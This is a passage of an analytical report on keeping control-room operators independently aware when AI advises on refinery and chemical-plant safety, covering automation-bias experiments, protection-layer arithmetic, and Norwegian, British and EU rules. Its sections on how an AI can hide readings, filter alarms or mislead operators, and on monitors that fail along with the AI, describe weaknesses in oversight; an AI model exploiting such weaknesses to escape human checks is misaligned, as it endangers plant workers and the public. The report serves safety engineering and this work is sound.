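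Pupil size did differ during critical alarms, averaging about 3.3 millimetres across in participants with the AI and 3.5 to 3.6 in the others. A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers conclude that the AI reduced cognitive load. That is plausible, but pupils also respond to light, and the two groups were looking at different parts of the screen. Even if the AI did reduce effort, that could be good or bad. It may have spared participants a tedious search through procedures, or the thinking by which the others came to understand the fault.

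Most of the participants had never worked in a control room, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge. Experienced operators might check the advice more or need it less. Two of the researchers, including Mietkiewicz, worked for Hugin Expert, whose software runs the network of probabilities. This is a reason for caution about the favourable results on speed and workload, but less so about the loss of awareness, since that finding would not help the company sell its software.

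### What people do when the advice is wrong

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested deliberately wrong advice, which the formaldehyde experiment did not include. They ran a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system that automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within limits. The operator's job is similar to that of a refinery operator. The process runs by itself until a valve sticks, something leaks or a sensor fails, and the operator then has to find the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a response.

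The simulation also records how thoroughly people check the aid. Tank levels, flows and trend graphs stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The researchers can therefore see which readings a participant viewed before accepting a diagnosis and compare them with the readings needed to verify it. Participants also do two other small tasks at the same time, so they have to fit checking around other work, as operators do in a control room.

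Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following the instructions. The students first learned to find faults without the diagnostic aid. On a second day, the researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the others.

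The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid correctly reported the first nine, missed the tenth, reported two more and missed the thirteenth. It misdiagnosed the last fault. Anyone could click to see the readings needed to expose the error.

Seventeen of the 23 students (74 per cent) ordered the wrong repair. Most of them had skipped some of the readings needed to check the diagnosis, but about a fifth had looked at every one and still followed the advice. The students who caught the error had checked more thoroughly from the beginning. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, they looked at an average of 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who later ordered the wrong repair.

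Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, found a much lower error rate in a larger experiment. They tested 88 engineering students, who first had to pass a test in diagnosing faults without help. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Half of the students had also seen it make an error at the start of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen this early error followed the final wrong diagnosis (20 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen it (5 per cent). Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no reliable difference.

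The gap between 74 and 20 per cent shows how much the error rate depends on the circumstances. The students in the 2010 experiment had shown in a test that they could diagnose faults themselves. Even those who had never seen the aid fail checked 92 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with an average of about 60 per cent in the 2008 experiment. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the test. Neither error rate is an estimate of how often refinery operators would follow bad advice.

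Of the 11 students who made the error in Reichenbach and colleagues' study, six had skipped some of the readings and five had looked at all of them. When the researchers asked these five afterwards what they had seen, four appeared to have taken in little or nothing, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. People can also notice that a reading contradicts the aid and decide to believe the aid. So a record that an operator opened the right trend graph before accepting a recommendation does not prove that the operator checked the recommendation against it.

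### What people learn from a failure

Seeing the aid fail made people more careful, but mainly about the kind of failure they had seen. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen the aid miss faults in training kept a closer watch while it was silent, clicking on about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 per cent of them also overlooked the fault, compared with 80 per cent of the students who had only been told that failures were possible.

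By the second missed fault, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared, because only 22 per cent of the students who had merely been warned overlooked it. Experiencing one real failure had apparently made them more watchful than the warning had. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference at the first missed fault is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

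Students whose training had included missed faults still ordered the wrong repair about as often as the others when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by their group in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the plant more closely while the aid raised no alarm. People seem to judge the reliability of alarms and diagnoses separately, even when one device provides both. An operator who has learned to doubt an AI's recommendations may therefore still assume that the plant is fine when the AI raises no alarm.

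A single failure by an automated aid can affect its users for some time. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, trust fell sharply after a wrong diagnosis and recovered only slowly as the aid gave correct ones. Over a two-hour session, students who had seen an early error continued to check more than students who had not, looking at 97 per cent of the necessary readings. None of these experiments tested participants again weeks later, the interval that would matter at a plant where the AI seldom fails.

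A review co-written by Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The experiments support the conclusion about instructions, since students made errors even though the researchers had warned all of them to check the aid. Experience of failure reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The finding about experts matters more for plants, because it means that managers cannot dismiss the experiments just because the participants were students.

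### Whether more automation means less awareness

Automated aids differ in how much of the operator's job they take over. Researchers often divide the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An alarm that names a specific problem does more than a general alarm, and an aid that also recommends a response does more still. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a common expectation that performance improves and workload falls as the degree of automation increases, but that operators lose track of the process if the automation does too much. On this view, a medium degree of automation that keeps the operator involved is best.

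Early experiments disagreed about how much automation best preserves operators' awareness and skills. Several by Endsley and her colleagues favoured a medium degree of automation. A 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, using the spacecraft simulation, compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator objected in time. People with the more automated aid coped better when the automation later failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But they also had a fixed interval in which to object, so they worked under different time pressure, and practice also affected the results.

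In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots had to deal with ice on their aircraft. One aid showed them whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the information was right. When it was wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and worst with the aid that made recommendations. They followed it even though they could feel the aircraft's movements, which were independent evidence that it was wrong.

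Manzey and colleagues compared three aids in the spacecraft simulation, using 56 engineering students. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. Some students worked with no aid. All the aids improved performance and reduced reported workload. Students had difficulty returning to manual work only after using the aid that carried out the actions. But they were prone to accept wrong diagnoses with all three aids, whatever else the aid did. (The second experiment in the same paper appears to be the 2010 study by Reichenbach and colleagues, so it does not add a separate result.)

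In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments to examine how the degree of automation affected routine performance, performance after the automation failed, workload and situation awareness. More automation improved routine performance, but it tended to reduce situation awareness and make failures harder to handle. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

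Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that this trade-off applies to real control rooms. They did not find it when they tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Both sides have a point. Most laboratory tasks are much simpler than running a plant, and most participants are beginners, whereas professional operators work in crews, know their process and have other sources of information. But few such crews are available for research, so a study of them can easily miss a moderate effect. A study in which the automation works also gives little indication of what a crew would do if it failed.

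The disagreement matters to a company deciding whether its AI system should only diagnose problems or also recommend actions. The combined results and the experiment with pilots both favour diagnosis only. Operators would still need independent awareness of the plant, however, because Manzey's students accepted wrong diagnoses even from an aid that only diagnosed.

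## Deciding where operators need an independent view

To keep operators' awareness independent of the AI system, companies have to pay to install and maintain separate instruments, and operators have to spend time looking at them and practising running the plant without the AI. No company can do this for every reading, so each has to decide which upsets its operators must be able to recognise without the AI and which it can leave to automatic protection.

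### Why an AI error may raise no alarm

DNV's report for Havtil makes the fullest argument for independence. It starts from the principle in Norwegian offshore regulation that even a carefully designed system will sometimes fail, and that separate safeguards must then keep the failure from becoming an accident. Markussen and colleagues apply this principle to AI.

An AI system can lead a plant into an unsafe state because of bad data, a programming error or a situation missing from its training. This may not trigger an alarm, because a model in an unfamiliar situation still produces an answer that looks like any other. Many of the remaining safeguards, such as overriding the AI, switching to a separate controller or shutting the process down, depend on a person noticing the problem early enough for the action to help. If an operator's only evidence comes from the AI system, the error that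 created the danger also hides it, so the operator needs evidence from outside that system.

If the methanol tank's estimated level leaves out a delivery, for example, an AI system that uses the estimate will also be wrong about the time available after a nitrogen failure. None of its data conflict, so no alarm sounds. Someone who has seen the level in a gauge glass, or who remembers the tanker arriving, can tell the estimate is wrong.

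Operators must also have a way to act on the plant that is independent of the AI. Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override does not count as an independent safeguard if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI.

The first step of the argument is a little weaker than it looks, because engineers can build AI systems that flag uncertain predictions. DNV's list of precautions includes checks on incoming data and estimates of how uncertain each prediction is, which will catch some errors. But a monitor that shares the AI's sensors and software can fail along with it, so operators cannot count on a warning every time.

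DNV also acknowledges that detection is hard for people. Operators who work from raw measurements need a deep understanding of the process, which in most cases is far more valuable than understanding the AI. Even experts struggle to spot small deviations, which matter most where a plant runs close to its limits. Markussen and colleagues warn that operators who supervise capable systems often become "button pushers" who accept whatever the system proposes. They therefore want the industry to explore automatic detection as well, and Havtil repeats that advice. A sceptic could ask why a company should rely on people at all.

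### Whether a less reliable person can help

If the AI recognises upsets better than the operators do, asking them to check it may seem pointless. A small calculation with invented figures shows why it can still be worthwhile. Suppose the AI misses 2 per cent of upsets and an operator working independently misses 10 per cent. Let b be the share of the AI's misses in which the operator simply follows the AI and assumes that all is well. In the other cases the operator looks at the plant and misses the upset one time in ten. The probability that both miss an upset is then

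0.02 × [b + (1 − b) × 0.1].

If the operator never just follows the AI, b is 0 and both miss 1 upset in 500. If the operator always follows it, b is 1 and both miss 1 in 50, the same as the AI alone. An operator who always looks can therefore cut missed upsets to a tenth, even if they are five times as likely as the AI to miss one. If the operator follows the AI in three out of ten of its misses, b is 0.3 and both miss about 1 in 135, nearly four times the rate when the operator always looks.

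Making the operator more skilful does little to make up for this. If b stays at 0.3 and better training reduces the operator's own miss rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the operator and the AI still both miss about 1 upset in 163. Halving b to 0.15 without improving the operator's skill lowers that to about 1 in 213. With these figures, getting operators to look at the plant prevents more missed upsets than training them to read it better.

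Nobody has measured b in a working refinery. In the spacecraft experiments, 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned about failures overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18 per cent of those who had already seen it miss some. These percentages replace the whole bracket in the formula, because they include students who looked but failed to see the problem. If an AI misses 2 per cent of upsets, the operators would also miss the problem in about 1 in 60 upsets at the higher percentage and 1 in 280 at the lower. Students are a poor stand-in for a refinery crew, but the range shows how much depends on the operators' habits.

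The calculation also assumes that upsets the AI misses are no harder than others for the operator to detect. That may be too generous, since both can miss a slow leak or a small drift in temperature, and separate instruments don't help if the change is too small for anyone to notice on them. If an operator who never follows the AI misses 40 per cent of the upsets that the AI misses, both miss 1 upset in 125, slightly worse than the result for b = 0.3.

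So far the AI has been very good. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, write that many models may currently show accuracies of 70, 80 or 90 per cent in testing. Accuracy is not the same as the share of upsets detected. Since upsets are rare, a model that never predicted one could still be right nearly all the time. But the figures are a reason to repeat the calculation with weaker systems:

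| Share of upsets the AI misses | Both miss, b = 0 | Both miss, b = 0.3 | Both miss, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 135 | 1 in 50 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 10 |
| 30% | 1 in 33 | 1 in 9 | 3 in 10 |

An operator working without an AI misses 10 per cent of upsets. With an AI that misses 30 per cent, the two together miss more upsets than the operator would alone when b exceeds about 0.26. Adding such an AI could therefore make the plant less safe, even though the operators can still see everything they saw before.

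### When checking leads to wrong interventions

Operators who distrust an AI system may also intervene when it is right. At Three Mile Island the emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators cut the flow.

The risk grows with the number of checks, because most of them take place when nothing is wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a plant has 10 upsets a year and the AI misses 2 per cent of them, or 0.2 a year. An independent operator catches nine-tenths of these, about 0.18 a year. If the operator checks the plant every hour, or 8,760 times a year, and sees a nonexistent problem in only 1 check out of 1,000, the result would be almost nine unnecessary interventions a year. That is about 49 for each upset that the operator catches and the AI missed.

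Whether this is acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. The AI in the formaldehyde experiment used a cost of about $1 million for an explosion in the tank. If every missed upset ended in an explosion, the checks would be worthwhile as long as an unnecessary intervention cost less than about $20,000. But when the operator misses an upset, a safety instrumented system may still prevent the explosion. If that system fails 1 time in 100, the expected cost of a missed upset is $10,000, and the limit for an unnecessary intervention drops to about $200. Fully counting possible deaths would raise both limits a great deal.

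A slight suspicion is enough reason to ask a field operator to read a gauge, which costs $200, but not to shut down the plant. A shutdown also adds danger because the plant must be started up again, and the Texas City explosion happened during a startup. If there is time, it makes sense for operators to respond to a first doubt with a second reading or a small, reversible step, such as slowing the methanol pump. If there is no time, a needless shutdown is usually a better mistake than failing to shut down when necessary. Operators should have much less freedom to hold back protection that has already started, and should do so only if evidence from more than one source shows that it is making things worse.

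The objection therefore affects how operators should act on a doubt. It is not a good reason to take away their independent evidence, because an operator with a single source cannot find out whether the doubt was justified.

### What automatic protection can replace

Operators do not have to notice every danger themselves, because a safety instrumented system responds to some of them using readings from its own sensors. Markussen and colleagues accept that if those readings are enough to define the safe range of the process, a company may be able to argue that AI in the ordinary controls does not reduce safety. The safety system acts before the process leaves that range, however badly the AI behaves.

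The methanol tank's low-pressure trip, which stops the pump, is a good example. The danger is suction, which can be measured directly as pressure. The trip works the same way whether the pressure fell because of a failed nitrogen supply, a failed controller or a mistaken AI system. Operators who understand the upset may be able to keep the reactor running, but protecting the tank does not depend on them.

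The same trip could fail to protect against another danger in the tank. If the relief valve opens at a slightly higher pressure than the trip limit, air flows in and stops the pressure from falling far enough to trigger the trip, while an explosive mixture may be forming above the methanol. Designers can avoid this by having the trip act before the valve opens or by adding an oxygen analyser with its own automatic response. Without either safeguard, somebody has to notice that air is entering.

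Automatic shutdown is also unsuitable where stopping is dangerous. Markussen and colleagues give the example of the system that holds a floating drilling rig in position. If its usual controls fail, the rig needs another set to keep it there. Where the changeover is manual, the crew must recognise the failure in time and be able to take over in whatever conditions they face. The same applies to ballasting, which keeps a rig stable by moving water between tanks.

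Some shutdown functions also need a person to start them. For these, Markussen and colleagues recommend analysing in detail how the controls could go wrong, how an operator would notice each problem if no alarm sounded, and whether there would be time to respond. Adding AI can leave operators unable to follow the process well enough to start the shutdown themselves, in which case the company may need new sensors and logic to start it automatically.

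A safety system must also work on the day, and AI can weaken it without being connected to it. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies may use AI that monitors equipment as a reason to test safety equipment less often. For a simple device that fails unnoticed at a rate λ and undergoes a full test at intervals T, the average probability of finding it out of action is roughly

λ × T / 2.

A trip that fails once in 50 years on average and is tested every year is out of action about 1 per cent of the time. If it is tested every two years, it is out of action about 2 per cent of the time, so twice as many upsets get past it. At Buncefield, the backup switch was out of action on the night it was needed. The people who decide whether to extend a test interval therefore also need evidence that does not come from the AI.

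### Counting the safeguards

Engineers use layer of protection analysis to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. They take one accident scenario and estimate how often the event that starts it will occur. Then they list the protection layers, each of which must be able to stop the accident by itself, and estimate how often each would fail when needed. They multiply these figures to get the expected frequency of the accident and compare it with the company's target.

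Suppose an upset occurs once every ten years, the operators fail to stop it 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100. The accident frequency is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or one accident in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of whatever started the upset. If the AI system caused the upset and the operators rely on the same system to tell them about it, they are not an independent layer. The analysis then gives them no credit, and the result is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years.

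A large site has many accident scenarios, so even low frequencies add up. With 50 scenarios that each lead to an accident once in 10,000 years, the site would have an accident about every 200 years on average. At once in 1,000 years each, it would have one about every 20 years, which is well within a working career.

Giving the operators no credit is deliberately cautious. If they follow the AI in 30 per cent of cases and fail in 1 in 10 of the rest, they fail 37 per cent of the time overall, which gives one accident in about 2,700 years. But a company would need evidence for the 30 per cent figure, and few have any.

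A company also can't easily avoid the problem by assuming that its AI seldom causes upsets. According to Markussen and colleagues, the safety standards require engineers to assume that an ordinary control function will suffer a dangerous hidden fault more than once every ten years, unless the supplier developed it to the much stricter rules for safety functions. Britain's HSE gives a similar limit of 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Four years of trouble-free operation does not justify assuming a lower rate for an AI controller. If the controller starts an upset every year instead of every ten, accidents become ten times as frequent, even if every protection layer works as well as before.

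In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, HSE scientist Chambers (2025) tries out this kind of analysis on a self-driving factory vehicle whose navigation gradually becomes less accurate. Chambers assumes that this leads to a collision threat once every ten years. Of the four layers of protection, software that detects abnormal behaviour, a remote operator and a hard-wired emergency stop button each fail 1 time in 10, and a second collision-avoidance system using laser sensors fails 1 time in 100. With all four, the calculated rate is one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000 years.

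Chambers notes that the first layer may fail together with the main AI if both have learned from similar data. If that layer is not counted, the result only just meets the target. There seems to be another dependence, which the worksheet does not mention. If the remote operator is also the person who must press the emergency button, an operator who has not noticed the danger will use neither the override nor the button, so the two layers count as only one. With both corrections, the figure becomes one collision in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target. The example is a sketch and does not represent HSE policy, but Chambers concludes that companies cannot assume their protection layers are independent when AI is involved.

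The same problem can occur in control rooms. An AI system that predicts an alarm and an operator who responds to the prediction form a single layer of protection, because neither stops the accident without the other. The ordinary alarm does not add another layer if the same operator has to respond to it.

### What British and Norwegian regulators expect

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains that IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, allows an operator to be part of such a system. The guidance sorts alarms that protect against major accidents by how much risk reduction a company claims for them. If the company claims that an alarm and the operator's response reduce the risk by a factor of up to 10, they are classed as a low-integrity function. If it claims a factor above 10, they count as a safety instrumented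 system and need all the proof that IEC 61511 requires. In both cases the function includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment that carries out the operator's action.

An AI system that caught 98 per cent of upsets would reduce missed upsets by a factor of 50. But a company can claim that factor for an AI warning and an operator's response only if it treats the whole chain as a safety instrumented system. Even to claim a factor of 10, it has to include the operator's screen and controls in the assessment.

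Sources differ on how much an operator can reduce risk. Markussen and colleagues write that the standards recommend a maximum risk reduction factor of 10 for any safeguard that a person has to activate. HSE also takes 1 failure in 10 as typical of a well-designed system, but accepts that 1 in 100 may be achievable with regular reviews and exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. HSE wrote this when parts of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, were still in draft, long before language models entered control rooms. Neither figure comes from operators who had AI advice, and the formaldehyde experiment gives no reason to prefer 1 in 100.

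HSE describes an independent system as one that can "act alone", without relying on other safeguards, controls or shared services such as power. It also asks companies to consider shared maintenance procedures and staff. This would have been relevant at Buncefield, where one contractor looked after both the gauges and the backup switch. For low-integrity functions, HSE inspectors expect companies to keep control and safety functions independent wherever reasonably practicable.

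The industry guidance that HSE cites adds conditions for alarms that count as safety systems. The alarm should be independent of the process control system, unless that system also meets safety standards. Operators need a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and the company has to verify its claims about their workload and performance. The AI in the formaldehyde experiment may have given good advice, but it would not meet the requirement for a fixed response because its recommendation changed during a nitrogen failure.

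Norway has no separate rules for AI on offshore installations. In its 2025 letter to companies, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence and safety*, the regulator Havtil explained how its existing rules apply. If those rules require a fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown or process safety system to be independent, it must remain independent when a company adds AI to it. Companies must test AI systems under failure and accident conditions as well as in normal operation. They must also have enough competent staff for operators to monitor and control safety-related systems at all times.

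The letter followed discouraging findings by Lootz and colleagues, who drew on audits and industry meetings since 2018. Many managers and experts had said in these that their systems would be safe because a person would always be there to step in. Some of them seemed unfamiliar with research on the limits of human monitoring. User representatives sometimes joined projects late or considered only normal operation, and human factors specialists seldom took part. Risk assessments tended to cover one person using one system, although a control room has several people and many systems. Some suppliers did not tell customers when they changed an AI product.

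These are a regulator's impressions, and Lootz and colleagues do not report how many companies had each weakness. They also met developers who understood major accidents well and took qualification seriously. Still, their observations closely match the experimental results. A company that names the operator as the safeguard without asking what the operator will see when the AI is wrong has in effect assumed that b is 0.

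The lack of known AI accidents offshore is also weak evidence of safety. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Elisabeth Lootz says that companies have reported no AI incidents to the regulator, but also that the industry has no criteria for reporting them. An operator who corrects a bad recommendation would probably not think of it as an incident.

### The nine-agency guidance

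In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, led the work. The guidance is voluntary and covers critical infrastructure in general, with nothing specific to refineries or chemical works. But the agencies warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it.

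The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses. They want companies to set thresholds for when a plant should stop using AI, and to make sure the plant can return to conventional automatic or manual control. They also urge caution with AI that moves the controls, because a problem may escalate before operators know about it.

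The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They describe such models as typically belonging in business networks, away from the equipment. Three months later, Honeywell launched its alarm-predicting assistant, which uses language models inside the control system. The assistant only advises operators, so it may comply with the agencies' wording. But if operators usually accept its predictions, there is little difference between advising and deciding.

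The guidance does not help a company decide which upsets need independent evidence, or how independent that evidence must be. The agencies do tell companies to find out how often their AI raises false alarms and misses real events, and a company would need those figures to make the decision.

### Which plants the EU AI Act covers, and when

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as DNV's *Forsvarlig bruk av KI i petroleumsvirksomheten* (2024) summarises it, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 also names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. It does not expressly require evidence from outside the AI, but it is hard to see how anyone could oversee a system effectively without some.

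A hazardous process does not by itself make a plant's AI high-risk. AI can qualify as high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Markussen and colleagues consider this the most relevant entry for the petroleum industry, because it covers gas deliveries. An AI safety component at a plant that feeds the gas network would probably qualify. A refinery that makes petrol or a works that makes formaldehyde supplies none of these services, so Annex III would not normally cover its process controls.

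An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU product safety laws and needs an independent assessment before sale. Markussen and colleagues mention machinery and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in refineries and chemical works. They were describing the Act as it stood in 2024, so a company should check the amended list before relying on this.

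Lootz and colleagues write that AI in the offshore and energy sectors will count as high-risk because energy production, transport and distribution are critical infrastructure. That seems too broad, because the entry in Annex III is limited to safety components. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) also points out that not every AI system in the listed sectors is high-risk. An AI that saves steam on a distillation tower would probably fall outside the entry. Whether it covers an alarm predictor is less clear, and may depend on whether the company relies on the predictor for protection.

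The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. For uses listed in Annex III, including gas supply, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028.

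Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly. A gas plant that installs an AI safety component in 2026 may therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 14. Norway's requirements for independent safeguards already apply offshore, and HSE inspectors can already ask a British site to justify the credit it claims for an operator's response.

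## Providing indications that do not pass through the AI

Once a company has decided which upsets its operators must recognise without the AI, it has to make sure that the evidence reaches them. Most plants already have many suitable instruments. But after an AI system is installed, the screens alone don't show which readings would stay correct if it failed, because the AI and the operators may share a sensor, computer or display.

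### Four things an indication can share with the AI

An indication is anything that informs operators about the plant, such as a number on a screen, a warning lamp, a gauge or a colleague's report by radio. For example, a sensor measures the pressure in the methanol tank, electronics process and transmit the measurement, a screen displays it and an operator works out what it means. The AI can share any of these stages with the operator.

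If the AI and the operator rely on the same pressure transmitter and it sticks, both will be wrong. For example, the AI that Mietkiewicz and colleagues built diagnoses a nitrogen fault partly from the flow reading. An operator who checks that diagnosis against the same reading could catch a mistake in the AI's reasoning, but not a faulty flow meter.

Separate sensors may still send their signals through the same network or server. If the server freezes, both readings stay at their last values and the plant looks steady. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), written for staff who review digital systems at nuclear plants, warns that these systems can share networks, controllers, power supplies and display stations, which makes the consequences of a fault harder to identify.

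The AI's software may hide a correct reading from operators by choosing which trends to display, holding back an alarm, or opening a recommendation on top of the number that contradicts it. Readings can also be hidden without AI, as at Buncefield, where the tank's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows on the screen.

Operators can have their own instruments and still rely on the AI's explanation to interpret them. Suppose the AI panel attributes a fall in tank pressure to cold weather. An operator sees the same fall on a separate gauge and takes it as confirmation of that explanation. The gauge shows that the pressure is falling, but not why. The nitrogen flow would be a better test. If cold were the cause, the controller would be letting in more nitrogen to restore the pressure, so a flow of zero would rule that explanation out.

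An indication that shares part of its signal path with the AI, such as a sensor, can expose only some of the AI's failures. Operators who read the same sensor the AI uses can still see that the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion, but they need another source to find out that the sensor is wrong.

### Tracing an indication from sensor to screen

Engineers can find these dependencies by tracing each signal through the plant. They need the operators' help from the start, because operators know which readings they really use.

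1. **List the judgements.** For each upset, write down the questions that operators must be able to answer without the AI. For the methanol tank, these could be whether nitrogen is flowing in, whether the pressure is falling and how fast, how much gas space there is, and whether air is getting in.
2. **Choose the evidence.** Name the readings that would answer each question, and note how soon operators would need them.
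3. **Trace each reading.** Follow it from the connection on the tank through the transmitter, cable, power supply, controller and server to the screen. Record every calculation on the way. Somebody should also walk the route, because drawings go out of date.
4. **Trace the AI.** Follow its inputs and outputs in the same way, and mark everything that lies on both routes. The outputs matter because an AI that can change alarm limits or hide alarms can alter what operators see without touching their sensors.
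5. **Imagine a believable failure.** For each marked item, ask what operators would see if it failed with a normal-looking value. A blank screen is too easy a test.
6. **Fill the gaps and repeat.** Trace the route again whenever the company changes the control system or the supplier updates the AI.

The fourth step can become endless in a modern control system. NRC reviewers make it manageable by dividing the system into blocks, such as a computer, a local network or a software routine. A block is a set of equipment or software whose internal failures can credibly be assumed not to spread outside it. Engineers then need to know which indications depend on a block, but not everything that could go wrong inside it. If several functions use the same software block, one defect in it can affect them all, even when they run on different machines.

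The result fits in a table. In this invented arrangement for the methanol tank, the AI reads the ordinary sensors and has a panel on the operators' main screen:

| Indication | Shares the sensor | Shares the processing | Shares the screen | Shares the interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level estimated by the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alarm list filtered by the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
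| Ordinary pressure trend | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Pressure from the safety instrumented system, on its own display | No | No | No | No |
| Gauge on the tank, read by a field operator | No | No | No | No |

The last column can change during an upset. If the control room asks the field operator at the tank, "The AI thinks the nitrogen has failed, can you confirm?", the operator already has an explanation in mind. It is better to ask, "What does the pressure gauge read?"

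### How estimates and filtered alarms hide a dependence

Operators can mistake an estimated measurement for independent evidence because it has its own name and place on the screen. For example, an operator who suspects a leak from the methanol tank might compare the fall in the estimated level with the amount pumped. The two will match however much has leaked, because the software calculated the level from the pump flow.

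Operators cannot use a calculated reading to check the quantities from which it was calculated. This rule is easy to apply to a formula with three terms, but much harder with a machine-learning model that has 50 inputs. The supplier should list those inputs, and the company should treat the model's estimate as dependent on all of them. The screen should also mark estimates clearly. If the system replaces a failed gauge's reading with an estimate under the same name, the trend line continues unbroken and operators may never learn that the measurement has stopped.

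When the AI filters the alarm list, operators depend on it at the end of the route from the sensor to the operator. The sensor and the basic control system may both work correctly, so checking only the sensor would miss the filter.

A company can keep most of the benefit of filtering alarms and remove much of the danger. The control system can send the few most important alarms directly to a fixed part of the screen that the filter cannot change. Operators should also be able to open the full list with one action and see how many alarms the filter is hiding. If the count showed 40 hidden alarms, operators would have reason to doubt an otherwise quiet screen, even though they would not yet know what was wrong.

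The NRC guidance was written for digital alarm panels, but it suggests how to judge the risk from such a filter. A failed panel may prevent operators from acting even if every automatic safeguard still works. To estimate the effect, analysts can assume that the operators fail every time and recalculate the risk to the plant. They may assume a lower failure rate only if they can justify it, for instance because other indicators would let operators diagnose the problem. In a refinery, the same analysis would show which alarms are too important to pass through a filter.

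### The methanol tank when nitrogen stops

Operators can learn a lot from a few ordinary readings. Liquid leaves the methanol tank at 4 cubic metres an hour, for example, so about 4 cubic metres of nitrogen must enter every hour to fill the space. This agrees with the simulated plant, where automatic control normally keeps the nitrogen flow between 3.9 and 4 cubic metres an hour.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues calculate the tank pressure from the gas law,

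P = M × 8,314 × 298 / (28 × V),

where P is the pressure in pascals, M the mass of nitrogen in kilograms and V the gas space in cubic metres. The temperature is 298 kelvin, or 25°C, and 28 is the molecular mass of nitrogen. (The paper labels these figures as degrees Celsius and methanol, evidently by mistake.) Their model treats 101,200 to 102,600 pascals as safe and anything below 96,800 as certain to damage the tank.

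Suppose the pressure starts in the middle of the safe range, at 101,900 pascals, with an assumed gas space of 50 cubic metres. By the formula, the space holds about 58 kilograms of nitrogen. If the supply stops, the same gas fills a growing space, and the time to reach any lower pressure P is

t = (50 / 4) × (101,900 / P − 1) hours.

The pressure leaves the safe range after about 5 minutes, when the liquid has fallen enough to add 0.35 cubic metres of gas space. It reaches 96,800 pascals after about 40 minutes, when the extra space is 2.6 cubic metres.

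This calculation assumes a constant temperature and no methanol vapour. Vapour would slow the fall in pressure a little, because more methanol evaporates as the space grows. If evaporation kept pace with that growth at 25°C, the two times would be roughly 6 and 48 minutes. Cooling the gas by 2°C lowers the pressure by almost 700 pascals, as much as five minutes without nitrogen, so operators cannot tell from the pressure reading alone whether cold rain has cooled the gas or the nitrogen supply has started to fail.

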